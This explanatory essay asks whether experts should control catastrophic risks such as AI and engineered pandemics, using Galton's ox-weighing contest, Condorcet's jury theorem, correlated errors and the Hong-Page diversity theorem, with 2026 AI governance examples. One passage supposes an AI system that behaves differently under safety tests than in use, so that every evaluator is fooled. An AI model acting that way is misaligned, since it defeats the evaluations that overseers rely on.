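# The wisdom of crowds and the case for expert control of catastrophic technological risks

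## The argument for leaving catastrophic risks to experts

A catastrophic technological risk is one that technology creates or worsens and that could harm a large part of humanity. Engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are two examples. Such a risk is existential if it could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. People have long argued that those who understand such dangers should control them. The current version of this argument draws on research into group judgement. Its proponents argue that the public judges technical questions badly and that decisions about catastrophic risks depend on technical questions, so experts or some other small group should have control.

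One such decision is whether an AI developer may train a system much more capable than its last one. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made that decision alone. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (the match between an AI system's behaviour and human values and intentions). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if safety progress by January fell short. A few weeks earlier METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had studied Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation. It estimated that the models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year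 before, a pace that only Anthropic could change.

The US government has so far left decisions about new AI models to the companies that build them. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. Amodei wants legislation, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists government authority to block unsafe models among his proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to halt advanced development until a new department has written safety rules. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants superintelligence (AI that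 outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks) prohibited until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Someone who believes in expert control would require only the scientific consensus. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, so much of the public already wanted an expert test.

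### Galton's ox and the conditions for a wise crowd

The wisdom of crowds is the tendency of many combined judgements, under certain conditions, to be more accurate than most or all of the individual ones. The best-known example comes from a 1906 livestock show in Plymouth, where visitors paid sixpence to guess what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing, and the nearest guesses won prizes. Francis Galton, an English statistician, borrowed the cards on which the guesses were written, discarded thirteen that were defective or illegible, and ranked the remaining 787. He took the median, the guess in the middle of the ranking, as the voice of the people because a majority would have voted down any other figure as too high or too low. *Vox Populi* (Galton, 1907) gave the median as 1,207 pounds and the dressed weight of the ox as 1,198, an error of 0.8%.

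In *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, Wallis (2014) went back to Galton's papers and found that both figures were slips. The median was 1,208 pounds and the ox weighed 1,197. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was also 1,197, so it matched the corrected weight. The worksheets also show a single winner. The mean therefore tied with the best of the 787 cards, and nobody could have known beforehand whose card that would be.

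We can treat each guess as the true weight plus an error that everybody shares and a personal error. Averaging leaves the shared error unchanged, but the personal errors largely cancel because some are too high and others too low. If the personal errors are independent, so that knowing one person's error doesn't help predict another's, the typical size of their average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of guessers. The Plymouth guesses had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 62 pounds, so if all 787 were independent, personal errors should shift the mean by about 62/√787, or 2.2 pounds. But if some oddity of the animal had misled everybody by 50 pounds in the same direction, the mean would have been wrong by about 50 pounds, and adding ten thousand more guesses would not have reduced that error.

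Galton and Perry-Coste disagreed about how ordinary this crowd was. Galton thought the average competitor was about as fit to judge the ox as the average voter is to judge most political issues. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that most entrants at such shows were probably butchers, farmers and others who worked with cattle, and that many competed often, compared notes afterwards and corrected their next guesses. Galton replied that 800 people were too many to be mostly experts and that the wildest guesses seemed to come from amateurs. He admitted that he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future cards include the competitor's occupation. So we cannot tell from the founding example whether laypeople match experts. The task was also unusually favourable, because competitors had only one number to guess and the regulars could learn from the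 right answer each time, whereas nobody gets that sort of practice at judging global catastrophes.

The journalist James Surowiecki opened his book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) with the ox, and in it he gave four conditions under which a crowd judges well. The first is diversity: each person should bring some private information, even if it is only an eccentric reading of known facts. Independence, in Surowiecki's sense, means that the opinions of people nearby do not determine anyone's own. Decentralisation lets people specialise and draw on local knowledge, and aggregation is the mechanism that turns private judgements into a collective one. At Plymouth the cards did the aggregating, and they helped with independence too, since each competitor wrote down a separate guess and, as Galton noted, no oratory had swayed anybody. (The statistical condition is stricter than Surowiecki's. Two people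 who have never met can still make the same mistake if they read the same newspaper.)

A national public judging a training run does worse on most of these conditions. Few people have private information about the model, many rely on the same handful of news reports, and a general election combines opinions on taxes, schools and AI into one vote. But experts can also fail the conditions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls AI safety "a very small world", and people who share teachers, employers and friends may well make the same errors.

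People usually cite the wisdom of crowds as an argument for democracy. Galton judged his result "more creditable to the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment than might have been expected", and the Marquis de Condorcet had already proved in 1785 that under certain conditions a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. The case for expert control depends on those conditions failing. If members of the public make the same errors about pandemics or AI, consulting more of them adds little accuracy. However, this does not show that experts would do better, since they may also get these questions wrong.

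### Five premises

To get from a poor crowd to powerful experts, the argument needs all of the following:

1. The public's collective judgement is unreliable on technical questions about catastrophic risk.
2. A smaller, identifiable group is more reliable.
3. Decisions about these risks turn mainly on such questions.
4. When so much is at stake, greater reliability justifies decisive power.
5. The group would use that power for its purpose, which is to reduce the risk.

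The conclusion is that this group should have decisive power over catastrophic risks.

To hand control to the better judges, they must be identifiable before the event. Somebody at Plymouth did guess the exact weight, but nobody could tell who until the butcher weighed the ox. For a catastrophe that has never happened, there is no record of correct predictions to identify the better judges by.

The claim that the decisions depend mainly on technical questions is also less obvious than it sounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives three reasons against stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and it is possible to build AI safely. An AI researcher has special standing on the third. A student of foreign policy probably knows more about the first, and the second depends partly on how much people want the benefits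 and what they would risk for them.

Even perfect technical judgement would not by itself give experts the right to command. People accept every day that somebody knows more than they do without agreeing to take orders, so advocates of expert control appeal to the enormous stakes to justify that further step. On motives, Karpf grants that Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but thinks that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", and describes his proposals for regulation as a series of measures that all benefit Anthropic. Amodei himself does not ask for complete trust. He writes, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

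If each of the five premises has an 80% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). This is only a rough guide, because the premises are vague and can be true to different degrees. If one premise is false, the others would still support weaker conclusions. For example, if experts judge these risks better than the public does, that is a good reason to listen to them, whether or not they should be in charge.

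### Advising, deciding and ruling

Experts who give advice can be ignored. METR is roughly in this position at Anthropic. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

An elected body delegates when it grants a limited, revocable power to a specialist one. The Sanders–Casar bill would do this if it passed. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would bar anyone from training a system with 10²⁵ or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Congress itself would decide the largest question, whether anyone may build superintelligence at all, by banning it in the bill. The department's power would be revocable because a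 later Congress could amend or repeal the law.

In a technocracy, appointed specialists make the government's decisions. Italy came close between 2011 and 2013, when the economist Mario Monti led a cabinet without party politicians, although Parliament could still remove it. An epistocracy gives more formal political power to people with more relevant knowledge. Britain had a mild version that used a university education as a proxy for knowledge. Graduates could vote for a university's member of Parliament as well as their local one, until a 1948 law abolished the university seats. Some philosophers defend stronger versions today.

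Oligarchy is rule by a small group, whether or not its members know more than others. The United States in late 2026 has something like it on one question, the training of frontier models (the most capable ones). Six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it commits their companies to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and President Trump told reporters that the firms should police themselves. Several of the signatories know a great deal about AI, but they make the final decisions because they run the companies, and that authority doesn't depend on their knowledge.

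The political scientist Robert Dahl used the term guardianship for rule by a minority supposed to be specially fit to govern. The five premises, if true, would justify guardianship over one class of decisions. If the minority lacks that fitness, its rule is oligarchy. It can be hard to tell in advance which a new body will be. *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, in the Hindustan Times, reported that Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he named no members and did not explain how it would operate. It could be an advisory panel, a regulator or a club of insiders, depending on who could dismiss its members, what would qualify them to serve, and whether its decisions would bind the companies.

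### Four tasks in one decision

Controlling a risk means estimating the danger, valuing the possible outcomes, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Different people can do these jobs.

People who agree on the probability of a catastrophe can still disagree about whether to risk it. Let p be the probability that training a system ends in catastrophe, B the value of the benefits if it does not, and L the size of the loss if it does. Somebody who goes by expected value permits the training when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is less than B/(B + L). Suppose that experts put p at 0.5% and everybody believes them. A person who thinks the loss is 99 times as large as the benefit will accept a risk of up to 1%, and so permits the training. A person who thinks it is 999 times as large will accept only 0.1%, and so does not. They agree on the science but disagree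 about how much a cure for a disease weighs against the end of a civilisation. A better estimate of p will bring them to the same decision only if it falls outside the range between their thresholds.

An elected legislature could therefore ask specialists to estimate p, decide how much danger the benefits are worth, and then leave enforcement to specialists. Under the five-premise argument, the experts would also make that decision, which requires weighing the outcomes and so would depend on their values as well as their knowledge.

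A rule can look complete on paper but lack enforcement. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that besides the training delay, Anthropic adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it for research on more capable successors. Anthropic chose the length of the wait and can change it, since the rule is voluntary. Amodei proposes embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, with access like an employee's, and cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. Karpf responds that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them to be and backs the requirement with heavy fines.

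## When a majority is likely to be right

The argument for expert control assumes that the public's collective judgement is unreliable on technical questions. Condorcet's jury theorem is the usual tool for assessing that assumption, because it gives conditions under which a large majority is almost certain to be right. The theorem also comes up in debates about AI. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) mentions one over whether ethics experts or the people affected by AI systems should decide what those systems value.

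### Condorcet's theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, to rule out ties, vote between two options, exactly one of which is correct. A voter's competence is the probability of picking the correct option. Condorcet assumed that all voters have the same competence, above one half, and that their votes are statistically independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that under these assumptions, a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows.

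The probability of a correct majority is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Each term is the probability that exactly k voters are right. C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick those k voters out of n, and pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the probability that those voters are right and the rest wrong. For nine independent experts with a competence of 0.7, we add the terms for five, six, seven, eight and nine correct votes and get a 90% chance that the majority is right. A large group can also make up for very weak individual judgement. If 1,001 independent citizens each have a competence of 0.55, barely better than a coin toss, their majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

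Adding two voters to a group with an odd number shows why size helps. The new voters can change the result only if the existing majority leads by one vote. A majority that narrow is right with probability p and wrong with probability 1 − p. The new voters correct a wrong majority if both are right, which has probability p², and overturn a right one if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − p)². The chance of a gain is therefore proportional to (1 − p)p² and the chance of a loss to p(1 − p)², so a gain is more likely than a loss whenever p is above one half.

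If p is below one half, the same reasoning shows that each added pair makes the majority less likely to be right. A single citizen with a competence of 0.45 is right 45% of the time, but a majority of 1,001 such citizens is right less than 0.1% of the time. Reducing each person's competence from 0.55 to 0.45, a difference of one answer in ten, is therefore enough to turn a majority that is nearly always right into one that is nearly always wrong.

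The theorem therefore cannot be used to defend democracy until somebody shows that voters are competent on the question at hand. Romaniega's *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that the theorem's conclusion almost surely fails when voters' competences are drawn at random from a distribution that favours neither competence nor incompetence. Anyone who uses the theorem to recommend a large panel of experts must likewise show that the experts are competent on the question.

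(With more than two options the requirement is weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2001 result by List and Goodin in which each independent voter need only be likelier to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. With five options, a competence of 0.3 could be enough.)

### Common causes of error

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it does not make them independent in Condorcet's sense. They may still read the same newspaper, think in the same concepts or sit in the same overheated courtroom. If one reader of the newspaper answers a question correctly, its report is more likely to have been accurate, so the other readers are more likely to be right too. Their errors are correlated for the same reason. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes independence as perhaps the hardest of Condorcet's assumptions to relax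 and arguably the most important in practice.

Dietrich (2008) gives an extreme example in *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*. If we discovered that 99 of the first 100 voters had chosen the wrong option, we would suspect that something had misled them all and expect the remaining voter to be wrong too. But if the voters were independent, we could infer nothing about that person from the 99 mistakes.

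A little dependence between voters can cancel the advantage of numbers. *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) gives an example in which voters and an opinion leader each have a 0.6 probability of being right. Each voter copies the leader with probability 0.2 and otherwise decides alone. When the leader is right, each voter is right with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, so the majority of a large electorate is almost certainly right. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so the majority is almost certainly wrong. The majority in an electorate of millions is therefore right 60% of the time, as often as the leader.

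In general, voters must copy the leader with a probability below 1 − 1/(2p), which is one in six when p is 0.6. Karge found that if the leader and the voters are equally competent, the correlation coefficient ρ between any two votes is the square of the probability of copying. The copying in the example therefore produces a correlation of only 0.04. A researcher could easily overlook a correlation that small in a survey, yet it makes the whole electorate no wiser than one person. Real electorates have many opinion leaders, whose mistakes may partly cancel, but an agency report that most news outlets reprint could have much the same effect as a single leader.

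Many people can also make the same mistake when disasters are rare. If one proposed experiment in a hundred would start a pandemic, someone who calls every experiment safe is right 99% of the time but wrong about every dangerous one. A million people who do the same are wrong about the same experiments. A majority vote is useful here only if voters are right more often than wrong about the dangerous experiments as well as the safe ones. An expert with an excellent overall record could fail that test too.

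### The tension between independence and competence

If shared evidence makes votes correlated, we can restore their independence by considering only how people vote on a particular problem, given particular evidence. Any remaining variation comes from factors private to each voter, such as sleeping badly or missing a detail.

But fixing the problem undermines the assumption of competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, imagine a trial in which an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer on a security camera's recording. Jurors may be right in most trials, but in this one nearly all of them will probably convict. Competence above one half is plausible as an average over many trials, but independence is plausible only when we look at a single trial with its particular evidence, and there competence depends on whether that evidence misleads. Condorcet's theorem requires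 both assumptions to hold in the same setting, so we cannot take competence from the average and independence from the single case.

An observer usually can't tell whether the evidence in a particular case is misleading. As Dietrich points out, this would generally require already knowing the right answer, which would make a vote unnecessary. Suppose everyone judges a new AI system by the same safety tests. The tests may have been accurate for most earlier systems, but if this one behaves differently under test than in use, everyone who trusts the results will be wrong about it, and their agreement will seem to confirm their judgment.

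Dietrich and Spiekermann's solution is a weaker assumption, which they call a tendency to competence. Voters may do worse than a coin toss on some problems, but problems on which they have a 0.6 chance of being right must be at least as common as those on which they have a 0.4 chance, and likewise for 0.7 and 0.3 and every other such pair. If voters are also independent given the problem, a larger group is still more reliable than a smaller one, but its reliability no longer approaches certainty. It approaches the share of problems on which the evidence favours the truth, plus half the share on which the evidence favours neither side.

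In this example, the evidence available to the public supports the truth in 70% of cases and misleads in the other 30%. Each person has a 0.6 chance of being right when the evidence supports the truth and a 0.4 chance when it misleads, so each is right 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the time. The table compares majorities of these people with majorities of fully independent voters who are also right 54% of the time.

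| Number of voters | Correct majority, fully independent voters | Correct majority, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 9 | 60% | 59% |
| 101 | 79% | 69% |
| 1,001 | 99% | 70% |

The difference is barely noticeable with nine voters but enormous with 1,001, because a large crowd almost always follows the evidence, and the evidence is misleading in 30% of cases. No crowd of these people, however large, can be right more than 70% of the time. In the misleading cases, one person would be right 40% of the time, but a large crowd would almost never be right.

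### Experts have a ceiling too

The same calculation applies to specialists who learned from the same textbooks and work with the same data. Suppose the data support the truth in 80% of cases, and each specialist interprets them well enough to have a 90% chance of being right in those cases. In the other 20%, the chance is only 10%, because a careful reading of misleading data usually leads to the wrong conclusion. One such specialist is right 74% of the time. A majority of a panel of nine is right 79.9% of the time, and adding more specialists of the same kind cannot raise that above 80%.

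When J experts estimate a number, such as the probability of a disaster, and their errors are equal in size with a correlation of ρ between any two, the average of their estimates is as accurate as that of J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent experts. This formula appears in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones. Adding more experts can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which here is 3.3.

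New evidence can raise the limit on how accurate a majority can be. If each chemist who joins a panel tests a liquid separately, the panel gains new information as well as another reading of the old information. Experts have an advantage here because they can run tests that most citizens cannot. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that separate tests may share a fault, for instance if the liquid's acidity spoils all of them, and that political decisions usually depend on a limited body of facts. Even a laboratory that can test a virus many times cannot repeat a global catastrophe to find out how often one happens.

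Discussion makes people's votes more alike, since they now draw on the same sources, but it also tends to make each voter better informed. Rawls and others worried about the loss of independence. Dietrich and Spiekermann treat whatever people learn in discussion as part of the shared evidence, so in their theorem discussion doesn't reduce independence and usually improves competence. However, a persuasive speaker with bad evidence can mislead the whole group.

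### When voters differ in competence

So far every voter has been equally competent. Suppose instead that an expert with a competence of 0.9 votes with two laypeople at 0.6, and each vote counts equally. If all three are independent, their majority is right 79% of the time, so it would be better to let the expert decide alone. But a large enough group of laypeople can do better than the expert. The majority of 41 independent laypeople at 0.6 is right slightly over 90% of the time.

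Adding weaker members lowers a group's average competence but gives it more chances to outvote individual mistakes, and either effect can be stronger. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe an extreme case, due to Paroush, in which each new voter is slightly more reliable than a coin toss but less reliable than the voter before. The voters' chance of being right falls towards one half so quickly that a huge group becomes no more reliable than a coin toss.

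In a small group, even the members' average competence can be a misleading guide to how often the majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) points out that three jurors who each have a 0.7 probability of being right reach a correct majority 78% of the time, whereas jurors with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.1, who have the same average, always do. Grofman and colleagues give the example of a group with probabilities of 1, 0.28 and 0.28, whose average is 0.52 but whose majority is right only 48% of the time. These oddities disappear in very large groups. If voters are independent and their average competence stays above one half, the majority is nearly certain to be right, so an electorate can include many badly informed people and still judge well.

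When voters differ in competence, counting their votes equally is rarely the best way to combine their judgements. Suppose the two options are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A vote from a person with competence p then multiplies the odds in favour of that person's choice by p/(1 − p). If the voters are independent, we can multiply these factors together or add their logarithms. The best rule therefore gives each voter a weight of log(p/(1 − p)) and chooses the option with the greater total. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, studied this problem, and Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give the same weights. A voter whose competence is exactly one half gets no weight, and a voter below one half gets a negative weight because the opposite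 of their vote is more likely to be correct.

An expert who is right with probability 0.9 multiplies the odds of the answer they favor by 9, and a layperson who is right with probability 0.6 multiplies them by 1.5. If five independent laypeople all disagree with the expert, their combined factor is 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. This is less than 9, so we should still follow the expert. If a sixth joins them, the factor rises to about 11.4, and we should follow the laypeople. They then have about a 56% chance of being right.

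Shapley and Grofman give the example of a group of five with competences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Either expert alone is right 90% of the time, and a simple majority of the five is right 87.7% of the time. With the best weights, the group is right 92.7% of the time. Under those weights, the two experts decide when they agree, and a majority of the other three decides when they do not. The laypeople improve on the experts because they decide only the cases in which the experts disagree.

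Sometimes, though, the best rule ignores the weaker members. If three people are right with probability 0.55, 0.6 and 0.7, the strongest member outweighs the other two combined and should decide alone. If the weakest member improves to 0.65, a simple majority becomes the best rule. With three experts at 0.9 and two laypeople at 0.55, the best rule is a majority of the experts alone. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out exactly when the ideal weights amount to an equal vote among all members or only the most competent.

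*Expert rule versus majority rule under partial information* (1993) goes further in the experts' favour, finding that under some assumptions about how expertise varies within a panel, following the single best member is far more likely to be the optimal rule than simple majority, particularly when the panel is large. But Grofman and colleagues reported from work in progress that in large groups, weighting votes ideally seems to improve little on simple majority. Both findings can be true, since simple majority may be nearly as good as the best rule even when it is seldom the best itself.

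These weights assume that voters judge independently. If one of the six laypeople is an opinion leader whom each of the other five copies 20% of the time, their unanimous vote multiplies the odds by only about 5.7, so the expert's vote outweighs theirs. It would take a group of eight laypeople, including the leader, to outweigh the expert. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose judgements are correlated into blocs, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then weighting each bloc as if it were one voter. By that method, ten researchers who trained in the same laboratory would count for much less than ten who trained in different ones.

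Setting the weights also requires knowing who is competent. One of the thirteen theorems of Grofman and colleagues shows how to judge this without knowing the correct answers. If voters are independent and mostly competent, the people who agree with the majority most often are also the most competent, so we can estimate each person's competence from their rate of agreement. But when voters share an error, this method gives the wrong people high scores. If a whole profession has misread the evidence, the one member who read it correctly disagrees with everyone else and gets the lowest score.

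### From an unreliable majority to expert rule

If the public doesn't meet Condorcet's conditions on some question about AI or pandemics, its majority may still be right, because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary. But the theorem no longer applies, so we can't infer from the size of a majority that it is probably correct. This is good support for the premise that public judgement can be unreliable, at least on questions where nearly everybody's information comes from a few sources.

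It does not establish that experts are more reliable. In the examples above, the public's ceiling was 70% and the experts' was 80%, so a large enough expert panel was better by ten percentage points. If we swap the two figures, the public is better, even if each expert reads the evidence more skilfully than any citizen. We cannot work out from a jury theorem which figures are realistic for engineered viruses or new AI systems, so we need measurements of how accurately experts and the public judge such risks. Hong and Page argued that a diverse group can beat a more able one, but whether it can depends on how people solve problems as well as how they vote.

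Someone who rejects the wisdom of crowds because people make the same errors must apply the same standard to experts. If citizens were each right with probability 0.51 and their errors were independent, a lead of 55 votes among them would outweigh an expert who is right with probability 0.9, and the expert's opinion would almost never matter in a national referendum. Hardly anyone would accept that for a vote on virus research, and the overlap in citizens' information is reason enough to reject it. But if nine such experts were independent and agreed unanimously, the odds that they were right would be 9⁹ to 1, or about 387 million to 1, which is just as hard to believe. If they shared data that were misleading in one case out of five, the odds would be only about 4 to 1.

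This matters a great deal when one mistake is much worse than the other. Condorcet's theorem concerns only how often a group is right, so it gives equal weight to a needless delay and a catastrophe. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* covers decisions that also depend on the decision-maker's preferences, for which the best rule may require more than a bare majority. The person described earlier, who thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as the benefits are good, wants odds of more than 99 to 1 that a training run is safe. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, a six-to-three vote for safety by nine independent experts, each right 90% of the time, would give odds of 729 to 1, which is enough. If the experts shared the data that mislead in one case out of five, even a unanimous vote would leave the odds near 4 to 1, and a panel of nine thousand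 would do no better. Permission would then require better evidence, for instance from a new kind of test that does not share the old tests' faults.

When experts are more competent, the mathematics supports giving their judgements more weight. A legislature could do that by consulting several independent panels and discounting any agreement that comes from shared data. The formula for the weights would be the same if the experts held supreme power, because it describes how to combine opinions, not who should have authority. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others but denies that this entitles them to rule.

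## Whether a diverse group beats the most able people

Condorcet's voters choose between two given answers. But a group must often find good answers first, for example when it designs a vaccine or writes safety rules for a laboratory, and its members can improve on one another's proposals. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, modelled this kind of search on a computer and found that a team picked at random usually did better than a team of the best individuals. If that held for real experts, it would undermine the claim that a small group of the most able people judges best.

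### How the model works

In the model, 2,000 possible solutions lie around a circle, and each has a random value between 0 and 100. A problem-solver looks for high values using three different step lengths between 1 and 12, in a fixed order. This allows 12 × 11 × 10 = 1,320 different solvers. A solver with steps 1, 4 and 11 that starts at point 194 first checks point 195. If that is no better, it checks 198. If 198 is better, it moves there and checks 209. It stops when none of its three steps leads to a higher value. Its ability is the average value it reaches from all 2,000 starting points.

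The solvers in a team take turns. One searches until it gets stuck, and the next continues from there. The team stops only when it reaches a point that no member can improve on.

In one run, a team of ten random solvers reached 94.7 and a team of the ten best solvers reached 93.2, even though the random solvers had a lower average ability (85.6, compared with 87.1). In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the experiment with teams of nine on 1,000 landscapes (sets of random values), and the random team won on 97.6% of them.

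The best solvers lose as a team because they are too similar. On one landscape that Grim and colleagues list, the nine best solvers all used steps 4 and 12, and together they had only five of the twelve possible step lengths. Nine random solvers together have about eleven. A point worth 90 is better than 90% of other points, so a team with five step lengths gets stuck there about 59% of the time (0.9⁵), and a team with eleven about 31% of the time (0.9¹¹).

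Hong and Page also proved that, under four assumptions, a random team outperforms a team of the best individuals if the teams and the pool of candidates are large enough. They assumed that solvers never move to a worse solution, that no solver always finds the best solution, that one solver is better on average than all the others, and that wherever one solver gets stuck short of the best solution, another can improve on it.

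### The dispute over the theorem

The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks this theorem is trivial. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she imagines six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly pick all six at least once, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. If we instead throw the die 10,000 times and keep the fifty best solvers, we get fifty copies of the best one, and they all get stuck in the same places. So the theorem in effect compares all the solvers working together with the best one working alone. An employer with six applicants couldn't form either group of fifty, because each applicant can be hired only once.

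Thompson also found a counterexample to the theorem as published. If two solutions have the same value, solvers can move back and forth between them without ever improving. Adding the assumption that every solution has a different value fixes this.

Thompson attributes the random team's success in the simulation to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When Thompson built teams with the highest possible diversity score, they did worse than the median random team. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, dismisses most of Thompson's criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but considers the point about randomness valuable. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity does explain the result if we measure it properly. Hong and Page's score compares step lengths position by position, so it counts 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 as completely different although they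 contain the same steps. Grim, Singer and colleagues built teams that covered as many step lengths as possible, and these beat the random teams. This is a good answer to Thompson's criticism of the simulation, but the theorem is still trivial.

Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, spells out the theorem's hidden assumptions, including that each solver can be copied without limit and that everybody values the solutions in the same way, which is rarely true in politics. Together the assumptions imply that the random group always reaches the right answer unanimously. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, including no copies, ability beats diversity in a similar theorem.

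In *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, Barrett (2025) accepts that the theorem does not literally apply to real democracies but defends the mechanism behind it, which Barrett calls baton-passing. When one person runs out of ideas, someone who thinks differently may be able to continue. Barrett argues that this can help even when people have different values and must bargain.

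### From diverse teams to everyone

The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses Hong and Page's results to defend democracy, as Holman, Berger and colleagues (2018) describe in *Diversity and Democracy*. She argues that deliberation resembles the relay, because people improve on one another's proposals until they agree on the best one. Differences in how people think often matter more for this than individual ability, and larger groups probably contain more of those differences. She concludes that "the more inclusive the deliberation process, the smarter the solutions". When a group must be small, she prefers to choose its members at random, since nobody can predict which ways of thinking future political questions will require.

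Hong and Page's figures do not support expanding a diverse team to include everyone. When they doubled the random team from ten solvers to twenty, its average score rose only from 94.5 to 94.7. Ten random solvers already have an average of about 11.3 of the twelve step lengths between them, so the remaining 1,300 can add almost nothing. A real society has far more than twelve ways of thinking, but extra people still help the search only if they bring useful ideas the group lacks.

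The philosopher Jason Brennan, who defends epistocracy, makes a similar objection in Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Is Democracy Going Out of Fashion?*. He argues that even if many heads are better than a few, it does not follow that all heads are better than many. Landemore claims that democracy is likely to beat any non-democratic system, which would include one that bars only the most ignorant 5% of citizens from voting. Brennan finds no argument for this in Landemore's work, and notes that an epistocrat could accept the theorem and want a large, diverse group of knowledgeable voters. Page requires the members of a diverse group to be fairly sophisticated. *Democracy Isn't That Smart (But We Can Make It Smarter)* (Ancell, 2016) argues that Hong and Page's results suggest that some non-democratic systems would outperform democracy.

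Landemore could reply that we don't know in advance whose ideas we will need, so excluding anyone risks missing one of them. This is a good reason to listen to everyone, but people can contribute ideas without voting on the final decision. An expert agency that invited suggestions from the public would get much of the same benefit.

### Luck and expertise

Neither side can learn much about experts from the original model, because its best solvers are not experts. Holman and colleagues tested whether solvers who did well on one half of the circle also did well on the other, and found that performance on the first half explained only 1% of the variation in performance on the second. The best solvers were mostly lucky, because the values on the circle are random and have no pattern a solver could understand.

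The same researchers smoothed the landscape to make expertise possible. They gave random values to only some of the points and joined these with straight slopes, so that neighbouring solutions had related values. Even slight smoothing raised the figure from 1% to about 60%, and more smoothing raised it to between 85% and 92%. Some steps were now useful on almost every landscape, such as a step of 1, which can climb any slope to the top, and a step of 12, which can jump across a valley.

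Once the random values were more than about four points apart on average, the team of the best solvers won, although by small margins. Grim and colleagues found that random teams won again if solvers had a wider range of step lengths. Random teams also did better when all members made proposals at once and the team took the best, instead of working in a relay. The best solvers had the advantage when teams were small. Mixed teams often did better than either kind alone. In the relay version on smoother landscapes, the strongest teams consisted mostly of the best solvers, with one or two random members.

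These results show that either kind of team can outperform the other, but they don't show how many laypeople a real committee should have. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated Hong and Page's models in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* and concluded that the models are inadequate for weighing diversity against ability.

### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions about catastrophic risks have only two options, such as whether to permit an experiment. Hong and Page's model was not meant for these decisions, because two options leave little to search. Duijf (2026), in *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, modeled small groups that must decide which of two options is correct.

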